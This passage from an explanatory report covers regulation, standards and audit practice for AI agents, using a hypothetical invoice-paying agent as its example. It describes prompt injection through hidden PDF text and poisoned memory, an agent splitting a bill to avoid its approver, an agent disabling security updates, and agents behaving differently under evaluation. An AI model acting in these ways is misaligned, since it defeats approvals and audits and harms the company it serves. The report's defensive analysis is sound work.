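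The standards translate broad duties into steps an engineer can follow. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. Without such a standard, the provider has to argue from the text of Articles 9 and 15 that its measures are sufficient. European standards bodies planned separate documents for risk management (prEN 18228) and cyber security (prEN 18282). The prefix "prEN" marks these and the logging standard as drafts, so a certificate against any of them carries no presumption under the Act.

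The new dates are fixed. The duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the EU changes the law a second time.

Systems in service before a cut-off date are exempt from the high-risk rules as long as nobody significantly changes their design. This exemption may suit a scanner that stays the same for ten years, but an agent's owner would have trouble relying on it. The owner may change the model, instructions and tools several times a year, and would have to show each time that the change was not significant.

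### The guide from six cyber security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide is for organisations that build, sell or run agents. It creates no legal duty, but it is probably more useful to the invoice agent's team than the AI Act because it deals with agents directly. It sorts the risks into five categories.

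| Category | What the agencies warn about | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Broad access that nobody reviews after launch; stolen or shared identities | A payment credential that works for any payee |
| Design and configuration | Permissions checked only at start-up; unvetted outside components | The interface honours a permission that the duty manager revoked an hour ago |
| Behaviour | Shortcuts, misread instructions, deception and manipulation by attackers | The agent splits a bill to avoid the approver |
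| Structural | Failures that spread through connected agents and tools | A wrong total from the PDF sub-agent becomes a wrong payment |
| Accountability | Decisions that nobody can trace to a cause | The log names the agent but not the email that led to the payment |

The behaviour category includes an agent that must keep a server running and disables security updates because they cause restarts. It achieves its stated goal but sacrifices something its owner took for granted, like the invoice agent that splits a bill. In an example from the accountability category, several agents share the work of approving a payment, something goes wrong, and their separate logs don't show which agent or design choice caused it.

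The recommendations follow the agent's life.

| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Design | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity; build in points where a person can interrupt, approve or reverse an action; use several overlapping controls |
| Development | Attack the agent in a sandbox; test it at different levels of autonomy; restrict it to approved versions of tools; keep a way to return to a known good version |
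| Deployment | Build a threat model from current catalogues such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS; widen access in stages; make the agent stop and ask when uncertain; deny it write access to logs |
| Operation | Monitor tool calls and memory as well as inputs and outputs; check permission at every request; require approval for high-impact actions; hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it |

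The invoice agent's team has done most of this, but it has no plan for returning to an earlier version. It can restore last month's instructions and harness in minutes, but the model is hosted, and the vendor may already have withdrawn last month's version. The team should therefore keep a fallback that works without the agent, such as a queue from which clerks pay urgent bills by hand.

The team could also have launched the agent with less access and widened it in stages. The agent could first have listed payments for a clerk to enter, then paid bills under €500, and had its limit raised to €5,000 only after some months without a false request. The agencies recommend reducing an agent's independence when it fails, so the team should decide beforehand which failures would send it back a stage.

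The agencies also suggest having a second agent check tasks against policy before the first carries them out, and having redundant agents check each other's outputs. These suggestions deserve more caution, because the hidden text may mislead both agents if they run on the same model and read the same PDF. The guide lists such measures beside limits on credentials without ranking them, so the team has to rely on its own ranking of controls.

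### Whether paying invoices is a low-risk task

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but do not define either term. The invoice agent reads suppliers' bank details and moves money, which is hard to call non-sensitive. The guide's own example of an agent with too much access also handles procurement and payments. On a plain reading, using the invoice agent goes against the advice.

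The agent's owner could reply that the task is now low-risk because the payment interface allows only payments the company owes, to accounts the agent cannot edit. This is a fair argument about the payments, at least while the records behind the rules are sound, but it doesn't address the risk to the bank details, which the agent still has to read.

The guide does not apply the advice strictly. It recommends human approval for high-impact actions and short-lived credentials for privileged ones, which would be unnecessary if every agent did only harmless work. The sensible reading is that anyone who gives agents riskier work must justify it. The company can depart from voluntary advice, but the chief financial officer should record the decision and the reasons in the risk register, because a customer's reviewer who has read the guide will ask about them.

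The agencies also ask whether a team needs an agent at all, which teams seldom ask once they have a working one. They suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping the process. If most suppliers could send invoices as structured data, an ordinary program could match those invoices to purchase orders without passing any supplier's text to a model. The agent would then handle only the suppliers who still send PDFs.

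### NIST's control overlays

The October 2026 US practices on control incidents and NIST's tenets for agent identity are also voluntary. NIST's planned overlays would be more detailed than either.

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must use it for most of their systems, and many other organisations choose to. Since no system needs every control, NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. A control overlay adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system. It can add controls, fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, or explain what a control means for that kind of system.

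The outline NIST (2026) published in January shows how this works for predictive AI, which forecasts things such as machine failures. The overlay keeps the catalogue's existing control AC-06, Least Privilege, and explains that the organisation should give models and data pipelines, as well as people and services, the minimum access rights. Each entry also states whether the control belongs to the moderate baseline, when in the model's life it applies, what it assumes and which attack it addresses.

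NIST has not published an entry for agents, so this invented example shows how one for the invoice agent might look in the same format.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | SI-10(05), Restrict Inputs to Trusted Sources and Approved Formats |
| In the moderate baseline | No |
| When it applies | Continuously |
| Assumption | The company already checks inputs under the basic control, SI-10 |
| Explanation for this system | Any supplier may send an invoice, so the company cannot restrict the source. It restricts the format instead: the session that reads the PDF may pass on only an order number, an amount and a currency |
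| Attack addressed | Prompt injection through a document |

The "SI" in SI-10 stands for "System and Information Integrity", not super intelligence. Federal documents now use the abbreviation for both, even on the same page.

NIST renamed its COSAiS project COSIS on 20 October 2026 to comply with the executive order, according to the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Older documents use the old name. The page lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. The only outline on the page is the January one for predictive AI.

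In that outline, NIST planned to release drafts of a general volume and the predictive AI volume by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. In early December 2026, neither was on the project page. The volume on agents is planned last, and NIST aims to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. NIST's agent overlay does not exist yet, so vendors cannot truthfully claim to comply with it.

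Even when the overlays are finished, most companies will be free to choose which parts to adopt, because NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. NIST also assumes that users of the overlays have a security programme and the moderate baseline in place, though it has asked for comments on that assumption. A small company without the baseline would have to build much of it first, or treat the overlay as a list of ideas.

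The agent volume may also start from lower-risk examples than the invoice agent. ExecutiveGov's report on the August 2025 concept paper mentions an office assistant that creates calendar entries. For now, the team can use the controls from the predictive AI outline that also apply to agents, such as event logging, change control, output filtering and fail-safe procedures, and write its own explanations for them.

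### The Cyber AI Profile and the UK code

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is more general. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to AI. NIST issued a preliminary draft in December 2025 and discussed it at a workshop the following month. The draft applies each outcome to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI, and suggests which outcomes to prioritise in each area.

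The profile is voluntary. A security manager can use it to explain to the board where AI changes the existing security programme, but it is less useful for deciding what the payment interface should refuse. A company could adopt an outcome such as managing access permissions and still give its agent a credential without a limit. A control overlay would at least prompt the engineer to consider that credential.

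The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, is closer to what the invoice agent's team has been doing. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal, and it distinguishes developers from the organisations that operate a system. Under the code, both should analyse threats, manage the risks and review the threat model regularly. Other principles cover human responsibility, an inventory of assets, the supply chain, testing, monitoring, and the documentation of data, models and prompts. A company that edits its agent's instructions without keeping the old versions would not meet the documentation principle.

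The code is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards body, later turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. Customers can now cite a precise text in contracts, and auditors can test against its "shall" and "should" statements. The provisions are still not law, and EN 304 223 is not one of the harmonised standards for the AI Act, which the Commission requested from two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A supplier that meets EN 304 223 has useful evidence about its security, but it can't presume from that that it meets Article 15 of the Act.

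### A stricter sector: finance

An agent outside the AI Act's high-risk class may still be covered by the law of its owner's sector. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment institutions and most other financial firms. It covers all their information technology, whether or not it uses AI.

DORA does not apply to a furniture maker that owns the invoice agent, but it would apply to a bank that ran the same agent. The bank would have to list the agent in its technology inventory, manage its risks, record the contract with the model's vendor in a register that supervisors can request, and report any major incident to its supervisor on a fixed timetable. If the agent supported a critical or important function, the bank would also have to test it at least once a year and hold a contract that lets the bank and its supervisor inspect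 the vendor. Firms that supervisors select must also undergo simulated attacks based on real threats at least every three years.

These duties make mandatory what the voluntary schemes leave to negotiation. The furniture maker can ask the model's vendor for audit rights, but the vendor may well refuse. A bank that can't get those rights for a critical function has a legal reason not to sign the contract. DORA can therefore affect a software company indirectly. If the furniture maker's developers started selling their agent to banks, the banks would pass the terms on to them.

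DORA doesn't mention prompt injection or approval limits for agents. A bank could keep perfect DORA registers and still miss an instruction hidden in a PDF, so it also needs a threat model.

### State laws on frontier developers

Illinois, California and New York have laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These laws impose duties such as publishing safety plans, reporting serious incidents or accepting outside review. They seldom apply to a company that only deploys an agent.

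California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main planning duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law doesn't cover the invoice agent's owner, which has not trained a model. The owner only exchanges text with somebody else's model, and connecting that model to a payment interface involves no training.

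The laws also concern harm on a much larger scale than a false payment of €4,800. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers have to describe how they use outside assessors, but SB 53 does not itself require an independent audit, so a buyer can't assume that an auditor has examined a model just because its developer is in California.

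The company can still use what developers disclose under these laws. A developer's published safety plan and its reports on new models may help answer the auditor's question about what the vendor vouches for, but they contain little about how the model behaves with the company's own tools.

### Who has to produce what

The table separates duties from advice as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Force | Addressed to | Document required |
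|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding; from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products | Mainly providers, with some duties for deployers | Technical documentation, including the risk management system and test reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now | Providers and deployers of any AI system | None prescribed; a training record is useful evidence |
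| Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | Advice, in draft | Providers, deployers and authorities | None; a dated note of the company's reasoning is prudent |
| GDPR | Binding now | Anyone who handles personal data within its scope | Records of processing, and an impact assessment where the risk is high |
| DORA | Binding now | EU financial firms and, through contracts, their suppliers | Technology inventory, register of contracts, test results, incident reports |
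| California's SB 53 | Binding now | Developers of the largest models | Reports on new models; a published safety framework from large developers |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Advice | Organisations that build, sell or run agents | None; the agencies recommend a threat model, risk assessments and logs |
| UK code of practice and ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a contract adopts them | Developers and operators of AI systems | For those who adopt them, a threat analysis, an asset inventory and records of data, models and prompts |
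| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies; voluntary for most others | Federal agencies and organisations that adopt it | A security plan and assessment results |
| NIST's COSIS overlays for agents | Planned | Organisations that use agents | None yet |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary, in draft | Organisations that use the Cybersecurity Framework | None |
| October 2026 practices on control incidents | Voluntary | Organisations that train or evaluate agents | None; the agencies recommend incident timelines and transcripts for victims |
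| NIST's identity tenets | Voluntary | Organisations that manage agents' identities | None; the tenets call for a tamper-evident record |

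## Where current practice falls short of assurance standards

Evidence must exist before an auditor can test it, and be shared before a customer can rely on it. An index of what agent developers publish and surveys of organisations that use agents give some idea of how much evidence is available.

### What agent developers publish

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. They chose the 30 from 95 candidates, which they found with the help of language models that search the web. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change something outside the conversation, and handle loosely specified tasks. Anyone had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming. It also needed either wide public interest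 or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups, or had signed certain safety commitments. The 30 are 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documents, websites, papers and demonstrations. The same researcher filled in a given field for all 30 agents, and a colleague checked every entry. The researchers did not attack or test any of the agents. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of them gave substantive comments.

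| Type of evidence | Agents for which the researchers found none |
|---|---|
| A compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 | 5 of 30 |
| An AI safety framework | 10 of 30 |
| Data from third-party tests | 23 of 30 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| A safety document about the agent, not just its model | 26 of 30 |

Most vendors can show customers a certification, but few publish anything about how their agents behave. The four agents with their own safety documents are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that train their own models. In Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*, Staufer says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

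One cause is that no single company controls the whole agent. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, has a SOC 2 report, and an outside firm has tried to break into it, but HubSpot has not published that firm's methods or results. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers decide what their agents do. OpenAI can't test a customer's set-up it has never seen, HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. As a result, each can truthfully say that another party is responsible for part of the evidence.

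A developer may follow a practice without disclosing it. For example, it may share good test results only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and used "None" only for confirmed absence. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published compliance standard, but the researchers note that the others may comply without public disclosure. The index also leaves out agents built for one purpose or for internal use, such as the invoice agent, and its data is almost a year old.

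The figures therefore measure what an outsider can verify. A buyer who finds no test results should ask the vendor for them before assuming nobody ran tests.

### What organisations that use agents report

The most independent evidence about organisations that use AI comes from APRA (2026), the regulator of Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined a group of the largest ones and found that their identity and access management systems had not yet adjusted to AI agents. Few of the firms continuously checked for problems such as changes in a model's behaviour, and APRA found little evidence of contract terms on audit rights or model updates. Many internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI, especially agents. APRA does not say how many firms it examined or how many had each weakness. Because these firms are large and closely supervised, smaller firms with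 less oversight are unlikely to be ahead of them.

Nearly all the survey percentages come from organisations that sell a remedy. ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. It sells courses and credentials in AI auditing, and its questions covered all AI systems, not only agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) is about agents, but Aembit, which distributes the report, sells identity tools for software. According to Security Point Break (2026), the survey drew 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives more of the results.

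Two other surveys come directly from vendors. *Global CISO Insights 2026*, from the identity management vendor Okta, covers more than 300 security executives. The security vendor Cequence and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at large companies, according to SecurityBrief UK.

| Subject | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Fewer than half of security executives can confidently say where their agents are | Okta |
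| Permissions | 94% are confident that their agents have no more access than they need; 33% enforce least privilege | SecurityBrief UK |
| Permissions | 22% apply their access-control frameworks very consistently to agents | Security Point Break |
| Logging | 68% cannot very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's | Security Point Break |
| Logging | 39% report "logging and post-action monitoring only" as a control on sensitive actions | Help Net Security |
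| Stopping | 56% do not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident; 32% say within an hour | ISACA |
| Stopping | 12% have a documented shutdown process that they test regularly | ISACA |

The gap between 94% and 33% is informative even though a vendor paid for the survey, because the same people gave both answers. Many of them seem to trust permissions that nobody has narrowed. The 56% is harder to interpret because it partly measures what respondents know about their employers. A privacy specialist, for example, may not know how fast an operations team could act.

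These percentages are rough estimates. Even a random sample of 228 people would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points either way, and people who answer an online survey about agents are not a random sample.

In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, reported by The Paypers, only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents. Without one, old agents can retain valid credentials. When an agent exceeded its scope, 11% of organisations blocked it automatically.

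Some of the most alarming figures deserve little weight. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a press release for research that the data-recovery vendor Rubrik supported, reports that 98% of organisations have had a disruptive agent incident. The Cloud Security Alliance survey that IT Brew cited reports that 65% have had at least one agent incident. The gap probably comes from differences in who answered and what counted as an incident. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), a marketing article from a research firm, claims that 35% of security leaders cannot shut down a rogue agent but gives no sample size. Deloitte, which sells consulting, surveyed a large sample of 3,235 business and technology leaders, and 21% claimed a mature governance model for agents, but the respondents were assessing themselves.

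The surveys suggest that many organisations can't readily produce an inventory, a list of justified permissions or the record of a shutdown drill, and APRA's findings are consistent with this. But a company that had all three would still face a problem with the audit itself, because established audits are based on assumptions about systems that don't always hold for agents.

### That the system stays the same

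An accountant who prepares a SOC 2 Type 2 report tests a sample from the whole audit period and treats it as evidence about one system. Other software also changes during that period, but an agent can change more often and in more places, including its model, instructions, tool descriptions and memory. APRA considers sample-based and point-in-time assurance ill suited to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time".

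Suppose the invoice agent ran on three versions of its instructions during the year, and the newest handled 10% of the payments that needed approval. A random sample of 25 of those payments would include two or three from the newest version on average, and would have a 7% chance of including none, so the auditor would have the least evidence about the version that customers now depend on. Even three payments without exceptions would rule out only exception rates above 63% for that version, at 95% confidence.

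She can improve on this by sampling each version separately, and the company's weekly fixed tests give her evidence from between her visits.

This works less well for changes that nobody records, such as an unannounced update to a hosted model. The agent's memory is harder still, because the agent may add a note to it after any invoice. If every note counted as a new system, no audit could finish, so the auditor has to judge which changes matter.

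### That every actor is a person or a fixed account

Auditors usually test access by sampling accounts from a list and checking whether each holder's job requires the account's rights. Service accounts, which are used by programs, are simpler to review because an ordinary program does the same few things each time it runs.

The invoice agent has what looks like a service account, but its actions depend on what suppliers write. It acts for an employee in some runs and for nobody in particular in others. A sub-agent may exist for ten seconds between two quarterly reviews and never appear on the list under review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors accept that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to agents.

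Separate identities and short-lived tokens solve part of this. The agencies also recommend that whenever an agent delegates authority, the grant has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. An auditor could then review the rule for creating sub-agents and check a sample of the grants, without having to inspect each sub-agent while it exists.

An agent's identity doesn't show whose words led to its request. It also gives weak support to segregation of duties, which means dividing a task between two people so that neither can commit fraud alone. If one agent prepares a payment and another approves it, the access list shows two accounts with separate rights, but the same hidden text may mislead both agents. Two clerks would have to conspire or make the same mistake to let a fraudulent payment through. For large payments, the company should therefore leave the second decision to a person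 or to fixed software.

### That a control gives the same result each time

Auditors have long tested checks that people carry out by hand, and people are not deterministic. Auditors take a sample of a clerk's work, whereas one test of an automated check may be enough if nobody has changed the software. It therefore goes too far to claim, as a GRC Engineer podcast episode with a co-founder of AIUC does, that every existing compliance framework "was built for deterministic systems".

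Auditors usually test an automated control once and a manual control on a sample of cases. Neither approach suits a control that a model carries out. Because the control runs automatically, an auditor short of time may test it only once. Suppose a developer instructs a model to hold every invoice from a new supplier, and the model does so 98% of the time. The control would pass a single test 98% of the time, and would get through a sample of 25 without a failure about 60% of the time. If 600 such invoices arrived in a year, the model would fail to hold about 12 of them.

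Sampling also works better for checking a clerk's work than a model's, because a clerk's mistakes mostly fall on ordinary invoices, while an attacker looks for the unusual ones that the model gets wrong.

The company can move this control out of the model by having the harness check each supplier against the approved list. Some controls need judgement, such as deciding whether the description of a repair matches the work on the order. For those, the company needs to set a maximum failure rate in advance and run enough trials to check that the model stays within it. The measured rate may not hold for real invoices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions.

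### That a sound process means sound behaviour

Certification to ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 covers a management process, but customers often read the certificate as a sign that the product works safely. This is a reasonable guess for ordinary software. A company that looks for and fixes faults will usually have fewer of them, because a fixed fault tends to stay fixed.

Prompt injection weakens the link between following a process and being secure, because a team can follow its process perfectly, block a known attack and still be open to the same attack reworded. Vendors may also mistake compliance for safety, since Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security.

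The obvious remedy is to test behaviour directly. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to look for both AIUC-1 and ISO 42001, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO 42001 covers how the organisation manages it.

The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. If every test invoice came from a supplier with an obviously invented name, the model might treat those invoices differently from real ones, and the results would show only how it behaves in tests. Testers can reduce this risk by adapting real invoices, but they can't be sure they have removed it.

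### Existing frameworks or new standards

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors from across the Five Eyes intelligence alliance want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the usual threats. Treating agent security as a separate discipline could also leave two teams responsible for the same payment interface. But the agencies concede that the relevant standards are immature, and NIST has not yet published its control overlay for agents.

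Supporters of agent-specific standards think existing frameworks miss what matters most. Schellman, which earns fees from AIUC-1 audits, argues that established AI governance frameworks predate mainstream concern about agents. Zeltser, who is more sceptical of AIUC-1, agrees that SOC 2 does not cover agent-specific risks such as prompt injection.

To compare the two views in the invoice agent example, suppose an accountant carries out a thorough SOC 2 Type 2 examination covering security and processing integrity. The company has payment rules and logs but has not listed attack tests among its controls.

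| Failure | Would the audit catch it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs under a clerk's login | Yes | The accountant matches each credential to its holder |
| Somebody changes the instructions without approval | Yes | The log contains a version that has no approval |
| An administrator switches off the approval rule for two weeks | Yes, if the accountant checks every large payment | A sample of 25 could miss it |
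| The agent splits a bill to avoid the approver | Only if the accountant adds up the payments for each order | Each payment is within the limit |
| A false note in memory leads to a request for the wrong account | In part | The log shows that the interface refused the request, but not where the account number came from |
| The currency tool's operator rewrites its description and collects suppliers' names | Probably not | The company approved the tool, and the requests look normal |
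| A model update makes hidden text ten times as likely to work | No | Ordinary payments look the same before and after |

The audit is good at finding failures of access, approval and change control, but weak at detecting cases where every permission and record is in order and only the model's response to a piece of text has changed.

SOC 2 can cover the model update, because its criteria are general and the company chooses the controls that meet them. The company could add a control requiring outside testers to attack the agent every quarter and after each model change, and requiring the owner to withdraw the agent if more than 1% of attempts succeed. The accountant would check that the tests took place and that the owner acted on the results, and would report a missed test as an exception. The agencies are right to that extent, because the existing framework can accommodate the risk.

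But SOC 2 does not require the company to add that control, and a company that has never heard of prompt injection won't think of it. AIUC-1's supporters have the better argument here, since their standard names the test. The newsletter Resilient Cyber takes a middle position and argues that agent governance should be "an extension layer, not a replacement" for what organisations already have. APRA comes close to this position, applying its existing standards to AI but criticising firms for treating AI risk as "just another technology".

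An extension suits the invoice agent because its payment rules turn many of the model's mistakes into refused requests. Accountants already know how to test these, so the company mainly needs to add attack tests and a review of tool descriptions. An ordinary audit would have much less to check for an agent that negotiated prices with suppliers by email, because no fixed rule can decide whether a discount was worth a longer contract. The owner would depend more on tests of the agent's behaviour.

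The history of auditing outsourced services, including cloud services, offers a limited comparison. Before SOC 2 existed, service companies relied on reports under an older auditing standard, SAS 70. Zeltser, who has written about certifications from both periods, observes that each new one "finds its level over several cycles" as auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask. AIUC-1 may follow the same course. However, auditors of cloud services could reuse much of what they knew about access, backups and changes, while judging a prompt injection test requires skills that APRA found missing from many internal audit teams at some of Australia's largest financial firms.
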